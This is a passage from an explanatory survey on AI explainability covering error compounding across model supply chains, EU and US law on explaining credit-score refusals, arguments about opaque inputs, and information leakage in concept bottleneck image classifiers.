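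Even when C₃ is below 1, the error can grow relative to the true explanation, because models that damp changes shrink both. Suppose four models in a row each output one number, with a true slope of 0.63 (0.4 when squared) and an error variance of 0.1, so that C₃ is 0.5. For one model, the typical error is 0.32, about half the slope. For the four together, the typical error falls to 0.19, but the true slope falls to 0.16, so the error is larger than the slope.

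When each model in the chain passes only one number to the next, a mistake further down the chain multiplies all of the applicant's weights by the same factor. The weights in her explanation may then have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, but their order of importance stays the same. If several suppliers' models feed into the same model, or the CV also feeds directly into a later one, mistakes can change the order too.

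### What the proof assumes

The theorem needs four main assumptions:

- The errors in the firms' explanations average zero, have the same variance, and are independent of one another and of everything upstream.
- Every model is smooth around the applicant's data.
- C₁ and C₂ hold for every model in the chain.
- The neighbourhood in which the firms nudge the data shrinks to nothing.

It also assumes that all the models output the same number of values, but only to keep the formula short.

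The error assumption excludes biases that the firms share. If four firms use the same software and it overstates every slope by 10%, the joined explanation will always overstate the effect by about 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Errors in opposite directions could cancel.

The theorem also keeps the error fixed as the neighbourhood shrinks. Hopkins and colleagues say the errors arise because firms estimate slopes from a limited number of samples, but sampling error should disappear along with the neighbourhood. A smooth model looks more and more like a linear function as the neighbourhood shrinks, and 13 well-chosen runs are enough to recover a linear function of 12 inputs exactly. The proof doesn't derive the fixed error from sampling, though the assumption isn't absurd, because real services have other sources of error, such as rounded scores and language models that answer differently each time.

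Appendix A also argues that the bound is *tight*, meaning that some chain reaches it exactly. In the chain it constructs, every model multiplies all its inputs by one fixed number. With three or more models, the appendix's conditions can all hold only if that number is 1, so each model passes on what it received. C₁ is then 1, and any error makes C₃ greater than 1. If each model passes on 12 numbers and σ² is 0.01, C₃ is 1.12, and the first supplier's error nearly triples over a chain of ten. Surprisingly, errors compound even when the models do nothing, but we can learn little about hiring software from such a chain.

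In a workshop talk, *Adapting for AI*, Cen (2025) made the theorem's scope clearer by stating that there are chains in which the error grows at least exponentially with depth. *The Deterministic Horizon* constructs a worst case for document retrieval in which a 10% error rate at each of five stages gives a minimum error of about 41%. This figure comes from the same multiplication that reduced five steps at 95% to 77%. Real systems generally have lower error rates per stage.

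### Small networks in trees

Hopkins and colleagues then ran a simulation that also covered firms with several suppliers each. They arranged models in trees, with the hiring tool at the bottom. With two suppliers per firm and three levels of suppliers behind the tool, a tree holds 15 models. Each model was a small neural network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each network received the applicant's 12 features directly and its suppliers' outputs, and returned one number. To imitate real suppliers, the researchers made networks further upstream larger and trained them for longer on more data.

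The applicants were artificial, drawn from two overlapping clusters of random numbers. The researchers ran 50 trials with 100 applicants in each. LIME used 50 or 100 samples per explanation and varied the features within a radius of 0.1 or 0.2.

The researchers compared the two explanations in three ways. *Cosine similarity* measures whether the weights point in the same direction, regardless of their size, and equals 1 when the directions match. It fell as the trees got deeper and firms had more suppliers. The mean squared difference between the weights rose for the median applicant and for those with large errors (the 90th percentile). For applicants with small errors (the 10th percentile), it seemed to improve slightly, on a very small scale. *Recourse error*, the extra effort an applicant has to make because of a misleading explanation, also rose with deeper trees and more suppliers.

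Some of the drift may come from the missing term in the chain rule. Every network in the simulation sees the applicant's features directly, but the paper refers back to its printed formula, which omits this direct path. If the code followed the formula literally, the supply-chain explanation left out the direct path at every level and would be wrong even with perfect estimates of every slope. The end-to-end explanation used as the standard was also a LIME estimate, so part of the difference is noise in that estimate.

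Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the training conditions weren't necessarily realistic. They argue that this doesn't matter because they were studying the explanations rather than the predictions, and that they could have used untrained networks. This defence is only partly convincing, because C₃ depends on how steeply the models' outputs change with their inputs, and training affects that. A simulation with artificial people and no real suppliers can show that explanations drift, but an employer can't use it to estimate by how much.

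### Advice that costs the applicant extra effort

Recourse error is the measure closest to what an applicant cares about. Suppose she is 25 points short, and each unit of spreadsheet training would earn her 4 points and each unit of language training 3. The study measures effort as straight-line distance, so the plan that takes the least effort is 4 units of spreadsheets and 3 of languages. It earns 16 + 9 = 25 points and takes an effort of 5 (the square root of 4² + 3²).

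Suppose the supply-chain explanation wrongly credits only languages. To follow it, she would need 25 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 units of language training. The recourse error is the difference between the two distances, about 3.3. If the explanation had credited something irrelevant, such as the length of her CV, no amount of change to it would get her the job. Hopkins and colleagues capped the value at 1,000 so that such cases wouldn't dominate the averages.

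They found that following the supply-chain explanation consistently took a longer route to a different decision than following the true slopes. This is partly because, in a model that is roughly a straight line, the true slopes point along the shortest route, so any other direction has to go at least as far. The more useful finding is that the extra distance grew as the chain got longer.

### Suppliers who share a supplier

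The theorem assumes that errors are independent, and the employer may be unable to tell whether they are. Hopkins and colleagues describe *hidden interactions*, links between suppliers too far up the chain for the final firm to see. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and may know theirs, but seldom the whole network. In their example, a developer adapts a purchased model using a new dataset, without knowing that the dataset is linked to the data used to build the original model. The adapted model may then be overconfident about cases that appear in both datasets.

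In hiring, one supplier might score CVs and another reference letters, both using the same language model. The employer would take two bad scores for two separate opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' errors are strongly correlated, and warns that hiring systems could systematically screen out the same applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases to unequal rates of exclusion from jobs.

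Explanations could have the same problem as outputs. If the employer adds together two suppliers' explanations, and each has an independent error of typical size 1, the sum has a typical error of about 1.4. If both suppliers make the same error, the sum's typical error is 2.

A supplier's design choices can also restrict the employer without appearing in any explanation. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They trained base models to meet a fairness rule that treated the photo's background as the sensitive attribute, then adapted those models under other fairness rules. The stronger the original rule, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the adapted model. The developer's own rule made less difference than the supplier's, partly because of the experiment's design, in which the researchers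 retrained only the last layer of each network.

Later work has mostly adopted the study's general description of supply chains. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) borrows its comparison of a supply chain to a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated, and adds that limited visibility hinders audits. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discusses hidden interactions and notes that sparse data limit the practical methods for mapping these chains. Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the simulation or published a detailed criticism of the theorem.

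### Shorter chains or stricter suppliers

Hopkins and colleagues say that policymakers who want to require explanations can either keep the tree of suppliers from getting too deep or too wide, or make every upstream firm explain its model within an error limit that tightens as the tree grows.

A limit on the chain's length would have to count the points where one firm can't run another firm's model, because the trouble starts there. A company that owns five models in a row can explain all five end to end, so they would count as one. An employer also can't count suppliers it doesn't know about.

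How strict the error limits must be depends on the models. Suppose each one outputs a single number and has a true slope of 1, and the final squared error must stay below 0.1. The limit for a single model is then 0.1. In a chain of four, each firm's limit is about 0.024, and in a chain of ten it is about 0.010. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of firms, which sounds achievable, but it drops to about 0.007 if each of the four models stretches squared changes by a factor of 1.5.

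European law is not close to imposing such limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a recruitment system in which another company's language model reads the CVs, scores the applicants and helps draw up a shortlist. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm that builds the finished system is responsible for its compliance. The language model's supplier has to give that firm only high-level documentation about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only the authorities receive a more detailed technical file. None of these documents would explain an individual applicant's score, yet the employer must be able to explain the main elements of a decision to an applicant who asks.

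The Act requires the two firms to close the gap with a written agreement covering information and technical access. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model suppliers have far more bargaining power than their customers. A large bank might get error limits into its contract, but a small recruitment agency probably wouldn't.

### Running the suppliers' models directly

The developer could avoid the joined explanation by running LIME on the whole chain. Trade secrecy doesn't prevent this, but cost is the obstacle. Hopkins and colleagues say each explanation requires hundreds or thousands of runs, and they assume that firms would pay for them only if they had to.

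That assumption may be too pessimistic if few people ask for an explanation. At 1,000 runs each, explaining one application in 100 adds an average of ten runs per application. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) cuts the cost by explaining a cheap language model instead of an expensive one, after checking whether the cheap one is a suitable stand-in. For GPT-4o, the most expensive model tested, this saved at most 88%. Even with that saving, a 1,000-run explanation would cost as much as 120 runs of GPT-4o, and it would describe a different model from the one that scored the applicant.

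Spot checks would be cheaper still. Unlike the bank, whose scoring firm holds the applicant's credit file, the employer holds the CV and can change it. If a supplier reports that postcode had no effect, the employer can submit the same CV with several other postcodes and see whether the score changes. Punzi and colleagues list a similar test, removing items from a CV and recording the change in score, among the evidence a developer can gather even when the supplier's model is closed. A few dozen runs could expose a false explanation, provided the supplier still runs the model version that scored the applicant.

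## Two credit-score cases before the EU Court of Justice

An applicant may not learn why a score bought from an outside supplier was low unless the law requires someone to tell her. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled on the duty in two credit-score cases. In both, the agency that owned the scoring model kept it secret.

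### When the score is itself the decision

The earlier case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known by the name of the German credit agency SCHUFA. To predict whether someone will repay a loan, SCHUFA assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors in the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

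Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Article 15 lets anyone who faces such a decision demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have supplied it, since lenders generally don't have it. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in its own right.

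Article 22 of the GDPR sets three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring did. Third, it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. On this condition, the Court looked at how lenders used the score. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency has already made an automated decision by producing it. On this reasoning, it makes no difference if a bank employee signs the refusal, as long as the employee follows the score.

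Article 22 also prohibits agencies from making such decisions unless the decisions are necessary for a contract with the person, rest on her explicit consent, or have a basis in EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards. The German court doubted that Germany's law on credit scores was a sufficient legal basis, because it regulates how a score is used and not how it is calculated. The CJEU sent that question back to the German court, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

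The Court set no percentage threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The small lender with the points table clearly does so, because it never lends to anyone with a score below 700. If it lowered the pass mark from 4 points to 3, the applicant with 640 would get her loan, and so would anyone else with a good income, a stable address and few debts. Whether the lender still drew strongly on the score would depend on how many low scorers met the other conditions. The agency's legal duties would therefore depend on the lender's pass mark, which the agency may never have seen, even though its calculation of the 640 had not changed.

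A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores can also overstate the score's influence. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 such applicants, but 90 of those 95 earn too little to qualify whatever their score. The score then changes only five outcomes. A lender with a readable table can measure this by replacing each low score with a passing one and counting how many refusals become approvals. Measuring it is much harder when loan officers weigh the score in their heads.

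### What the agency has to explain

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and in 2019 a court found that it had not done so. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, also suggested that her credit standing was very good, contrary to the automated assessment.

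CK then tried to enforce the 2019 judgment, and a Viennese court appointed an expert to help decide exactly what information the agency had to give her. The expert asked for the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

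The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly exercise their rights to contest an automated decision and to express their point of view unless they understand the reasons for it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. An agency can't avoid this duty by saying that its model is too complicated to explain.

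The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The applicant who scored 640 might learn, for example, that one fewer late payment would have given her 665 and two fewer would have given her 700. This explanation is much shorter than a formula and more useful to her. However, an agency could easily make it selective by mentioning her late payments and leaving out her postcode. That would break the Court's requirement that the explanation show her which of her data the agency used, but she would have trouble noticing the omission.

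The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. An account that gave CK very good credit standing could hardly describe the process that got her refused. The Court held that if the agency had prepared a different profile for the phone company, she was entitled to see that profile and to an explanation of why its result differed from the one the agency had sent her.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had. The Court accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection. But an agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't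 allow this.

This provides a check that the bank lacked when it exchanged attributions with its scoring firm. A court with access to the model can have an expert run CK's data through it to see whether the explanation is true. Even if the model were too complicated for anyone to follow, the expert could change CK's data and watch how the score responds. But the process is slow. CK won her case over a €10-a-month phone contract in 2019, and the CJEU settled what explanation she was owed only in February 2025. Few applicants will go that far, so no one will test most of the explanations agencies send out.

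### Who answers for which link

The GDPR, American law and the EU's AI Act divide the job of explaining a refusal in different ways.

| Law | Why was the score 640? | Why did 640 lead to a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The agency explains, if the lender draws strongly on the score | The lender explains, if its own decision is solely automated |
| US credit law | The lender passes on up to four key factors | The lender gives its specific reasons |
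| AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear if the agency runs the model itself | The firm that uses the AI system explains |

The GDPR leaves a smaller gap in what lenders must explain. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender may not owe the applicant an explanation under Article 15, even though the agency does. The applicant could then find out how to raise her score, but not how much she has to raise it to get the loan.

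A lender can truthfully say a good deal about a credit score even if it can't see how the score was calculated. It can tell the applicant which agency supplied the 640 and when, that it requires 700, and that she would have got the loan with 700. If it has lent to people with similar scores, it can say how many failed to repay. It can't truthfully say that late payments caused the low score unless the agency told it so, and then it should name the agency as the source. The sentence "we consider your credit score along with other factors" would be literally true of the points table but misleading, because nothing else in the table could have made up for the missing 3 points.

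The two accounts together can be enough to explain the refusal. If the agency tells her that two fewer late payments would have given her a score of 700, and the lender tells her that it requires 700, she knows what kept her from getting the loan. The firms don't have to exchange any attributions. But this works only because the agency gives the lender a single number and the lender applies a fixed cutoff to it. A bank that feeds the score into 100 decision trees has no single cutoff to give her.

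### Specific reasons under American law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how the American duty to give reasons applies to lenders with opaque models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. According to the CFPB's later summary, lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. A lender can rely on the checklist only if the reasons it gives are specific and include the principal ones.

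According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The two lending circulars interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, and withdrawing them did not repeal either law. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they have less reason to expect the CFPB to insist on this when a model is hard to explain.

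When a decision uses purchased information, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies more widely than the GDPR. Its notice requirements cover anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. They apply without proof that the lender drew strongly on the score.

But the applicant may learn less from an American notice, which can accurately list "length of credit history" as a key factor without saying how much it mattered or how long a history would have been enough. The official commentary, which the trade association CDIA quotes, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. An American notice can therefore be faithful and still confuse the applicant, whereas the CJEU requires an explanation she can understand.

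### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope points out, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. So if a bank buys a credit score and a fraud score, only the credit-scoring model is high-risk. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for firms that use AI, the decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects and an adverse impact on the person.

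The deployer, meaning the firm that uses the AI system under its own authority, must give the explanation. A lender that runs a purchased model on its own computers is clearly the deployer. If an agency runs the model and sells only the score, the agency is arguably the deployer, while the lender takes the decision. The agency could then argue, as SCHUFA did, that it merely supplies information, and a court could respond as the CJEU did, by treating the score as the decision. A lender that does owe the explanation can describe the score's role without knowing how the agency calculated it.

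It is not obvious when Article 86 applies. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and firms shouldn't assume every deadline has moved.

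Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that no scoring system is legally high-risk and that nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR is therefore a better basis for requesting an explanation before that date.

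### Does an unexplained input leave the decision unexplained?

Both judgments assume that applicants need reasons, but some philosophers think proven reliability can be enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes Durán and Jongsma, who hold that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system if that system is reliable. Their standard of reliability includes expert knowledge as well as test results. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail it even with good test results, since experts don't regard faces as reliable evidence of criminality. Another philosopher, London, adds that doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would leave some diseases undiagnosed.

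On this view, a lender needs good evidence that the score predicts repayment but doesn't need to know why an applicant scored 640. Rudin would replace the score with an interpretable model wherever one is equally accurate. The agency could build such a model, but the lender lacks the data.

Buijsman argues that a reliable model doesn't guarantee reliable decisions, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. Participants were right in 55.5% of cases without its help and 53.9% with it, since they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Dell'Acqua found the opposite failure, too much reliance, among 181 professional recruiters. Those given a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort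 and did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy.

These results weaken the case for relying on accuracy alone when a loan officer weighs the score. They don't apply to a lender that uses a fixed cutoff, because nobody there can ignore the score or stop paying attention. It also isn't clear that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that showing people attributions has brought little or no improvement, and that the better results come from a few studies with explanations designed for the task. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one.

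His other arguments concern the person affected by the decision. She needs to know the reasons for it so that she can challenge it if it is mistaken and plan what to do next. A figure for the model's general accuracy doesn't help her do either. The CJEU's reasoning about CK is similar.

Buijsman accepts opaque models as long as people can explain the final decision, which they can if the model has a suitable role. One of his examples is a system for diagnosing sepsis that suggests possible explanations and further tests without indicating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors can then justify their diagnosis entirely by the test results. Another is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses all the others without AI, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. He advises against systems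 whose output has nearly the same content as the final decision.

A prediction that someone won't repay is very close to a decision not to lend to them, so the scores in both CJEU cases had the kind of role Buijsman warns against. A lender could copy the insurer by automatically approving everyone who scores 700 or more and passing the rest to an employee who judges their income and debts without seeing the score. The employee could fully explain every refusal. If enough of these applicants got loans, a low score would no longer lead to refusal in almost all cases, and the agency might also fall outside the SCHUFA ruling.

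However, suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, but one scores 710 and the other 690. The first gets her loan automatically. An employee refuses the second because her debts are too high. That reason is true, but only the score explains why the first applicant got a loan with the same debts. Buijsman says approvals don't need to be open to challenge, but a refused applicant may well want to challenge her refusal by pointing to someone else's approval. The employee also knows that every applicant whose file reaches the desk scored below 700, which could influence the decision. The sepsis system has a milder version of this problem, because the test results can fully support the diagnosis without explaining why the doctors never ran another test that the system failed to suggest.

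An opaque input leaves a decision unexplained only if it could have changed the result, as the score could have for the applicant with 640. "Your score was below 700" accurately describes the lender's rule, and evidence that the score is reliable may justify that rule. But she can contest only the score, and to do that she also needs the agency's explanation.

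## Image classifiers that decide from named concepts

Designers who control their own neural network can make it output something people can check. In a *concept bottleneck model*, an opaque network takes a photo of a bird, for example, and outputs concepts such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". A second model, often a simple weighted sum, then predicts the species from those concepts. A birdwatcher may not know how the network recognised black wings, but she can look at the photo and see whether the bird has them.

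Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes it with two functions. The encoder *g* turns an image *x* into a list of scores from 0 to 1, each estimating the probability that a particular concept is present. The predictor *f* turns the scores into a decision, so the system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). The predictor is the outer system, the encoder is the opaque subsystem, and the list of scores is the handover between them.

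The design is also used outside image classification. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that some software uses a language model to answer fixed questions about an input, then applies a rule to the answers to choose an action. Such software is a concept bottleneck model with the questions as its concepts.

### Training the two parts and correcting the concepts

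The training data have to give the true concepts for every image as well as the right species. Designers can use them in three ways:

- In independent training, they train the encoder to report concepts and train the predictor on the true concept labels. The predictor never sees the encoder's scores until both are in use.
- In sequential training, they train the encoder first and then train the predictor on its scores.
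- In joint training, they adjust both at once to reduce a weighted sum of concept errors and species errors. A wrong species then also changes how the encoder scores concepts.

An intervention replaces the encoder's value for a concept with the true value. Suppose the predictor computes 4 × "black wings" + 2 × "long tail" and identifies a bird as a certain species if the total is at least 4. The encoder sees a black-winged bird in bright sun and gives it 0.2 for black wings and 0.9 for a long tail. The total is 2.6, so the model doesn't identify the bird as that species. A person who looks at the photo changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the total to 5.8, and now the model does. Similarly, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can correct the model's value for that concept, which she could hardly do by editing pixels.

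These corrections are useful only if the scores mean what their names say.

### What a score can carry besides its name

Two species both have striped wings, and the encoder labels both "striped", but it usually gives species A a score of 0.51 and species B a score of 0.58. A predictor trained on these scores can learn to compute 100 × score − 54.5 and choose species B when the result is positive.

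| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Are the wings striped? | Yes | Yes |
| Score for "striped" | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 100 × score − 54.5 | −3.5 | +3.5 |

The model tells the two species apart perfectly, but its explanation for both is "striped wings", which is true of both birds and so explains neither decision. Corrections can also cause errors. If an expert correctly confirms that a bird of species A is striped, as the encoder had already predicted, the score rises from 0.51 to 1, the result rises to 45.5, and the model switches to species B.

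This is leakage, and there are two kinds. Both are defined using *mutual information*, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉᵢ* the encoder's score for it, *Cⱼ* the true value of another concept, and *Y* the species.

Task leakage: *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)

Inter-concept leakage: *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*)

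If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird is striped gives 0 bits of information about its species. The score for "striped" gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species, so there is task leakage. If species B also has a hooked beak and species A doesn't, the score also reveals the shape of the beak, which is inter-concept leakage. Real scores vary continuously from image to image, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

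The training method affects how easily leakage arises. In independent training, the predictor receives only 0s and 1s, so it can't learn to treat 0.51 and 0.58 differently. In sequential training, it can learn to use any differences in the scores. In joint training, the encoder can learn to create such differences.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, two groups found the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced the concept scores and showed that an encoder can report a concept accurately while relying at least partly on other features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the predictor pick up information about other concepts or about the final answer.

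In an extreme case, the concept names don't matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" as concepts and still got over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs. Terms from Roman law did equally well. The models they tested compute concept scores as weighted sums of image features, then compute classes as weighted sums of those scores. Two such steps are equivalent to one, so the second can undo the first. For example, if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are image features, and two meaningless concepts have the scores *v*₁ + *v*₂ and *v*₁ − *v*₂, half the sum of the scores is the original feature *v*₁.

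Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a non-linear step inside the encoder. They train that step only to match the concepts, so the choice of concepts now affects accuracy. But the scores are still continuous, so a predictor can still use the difference between 0.51 and 0.58.

### The case for removing leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from how designers train these models. Training rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information, so in the worst case, one score could encode the whole image.

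One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that pulls each concept's score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores have no upper or lower limit. Because the stripe scores of all striped birds are pulled towards the same number, they have less room to carry other information. Designers choose how strong the pull is.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left relevant facts out of the concept lists of five datasets. They measured how much of the uncertainty about those facts the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strongest pull. The first two datasets contain images generated by varying a few known factors, such as shape and colour. The other three contain photographs. One of these, CUB, has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species.

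| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest pull | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, most of the ordinary models' accuracy came from information outside the listed concepts. Almudévar and colleagues don't count the fall in accuracy against their method, because the concepts alone could not support 100% accuracy. Their method did much less on photographs. The reduction on CUB is within the margin of error, and they concede that removing all the information outside the concepts is hard when images vary a lot.

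In tests of interventions, correcting many concepts sometimes made ordinary models less accurate, as in the example with species A. Models with a weak or medium pull gained the most, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods performed about the same.

Almudévar and colleagues also object to the usual way of intervening on unbounded scores. Because no finite score means "certainly striped", the standard procedure replaces a concept's score with the 95th percentile of the scores to mark the concept as present, or the 5th to mark it as absent. They show that this does not account for how the scores are distributed and can produce values markedly different from those that probability theory would give. Their method uses +3 and −3 instead.

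### The case for keeping some of it

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks a model that gives up so much accuracy is of little practical use. If the list of concepts leaves out "scales", a model that decides only from the listed concepts cannot reliably identify reptiles. A list is complete when the image adds no information about the answer once the true concepts are known, which he writes as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0. Real lists are seldom complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. When the list is incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information some other way.

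He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the extra information to cover everything relevant that the concepts leave out. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the handover that an intervention replaces, so that a correction changes the concept without changing the extra information.

To encourage this, he adds a penalty to training. The model makes each prediction a second time with all concepts set to their true values, and the penalty grows with the error of that second prediction. The predictor therefore has to learn to use true concepts when someone supplies them. He can't enforce localisation directly, but he suggests it follows because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution.

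His main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. He compared an independently trained model with a *hybrid* model, which passes on the 22 concept scores along with 500 unnamed numbers. The hybrid identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. It predicted the concepts about equally well and improved more with interventions.

He then compared the five largest weights each predictor used for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the hybrid appeared to use the concepts much as the independent models did. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01.

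That comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers. If no input exceeds 1, five weights of 1 can add at most 5 to a total, while 500 weights of 0.02 can add up to 10. On at least a quarter of the birds (73.3% − 47.6%), the hybrid was right and the independent model was wrong. The 22 concept scores probably don't include whatever made the difference in those cases.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. The first point is fair, but the second seems to confuse explaining the model's decision with explaining the right answer. A leak-free model decides only from its 22 concepts, so they fully explain why it chose a species, even when it chose the wrong one. They don't explain what makes the bird belong to its real species, but an explanation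 of the model doesn't have to.

He also sets aside the worry that leaked information could carry accidental patterns, such as the snow behind the huskies, because all neural networks have this problem. They do, but people use a concept bottleneck partly to see what the decision depends on, and the list of concepts wouldn't show a pattern hidden in 500 unnamed numbers.

The synthetic benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues supports part of his case. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robots and controlled which body parts determined the type. An ordinary neural network was right 88% of the time. With the correct list of concepts, a concept bottleneck model reached 92.0% after someone corrected every concept. In a second version, the list named six specific foot shapes instead of the general distinction between pointy and flat feet, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other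 shapes. The model then reached only 85.7%, even with every concept corrected.

Before any corrections, two of the three leaky designs tested did better on this second list than the standard model, which reached 77.6%. One of the two, which passes on a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, reached 85.8%. The third reached 74.0%. After perfect corrections, none of the leaky designs beat the ordinary network. In the design that had reached 85.8%, a separate test could recover the missing foot shape from the numbers with 99% accuracy, but the predictor made little use of it because it had never seen those feet in training. Leakage can compensate for an incomplete list, but not reliably when new cases differ from the training cases.

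### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Almudévar and colleagues consider a model interpretable to the extent that its concepts account for the scores passed to the final classifier. Each score should contain all the information about its concept and nothing else. They measure this by comparing the scores with the true concepts and checking whether each score tracks only one of them.

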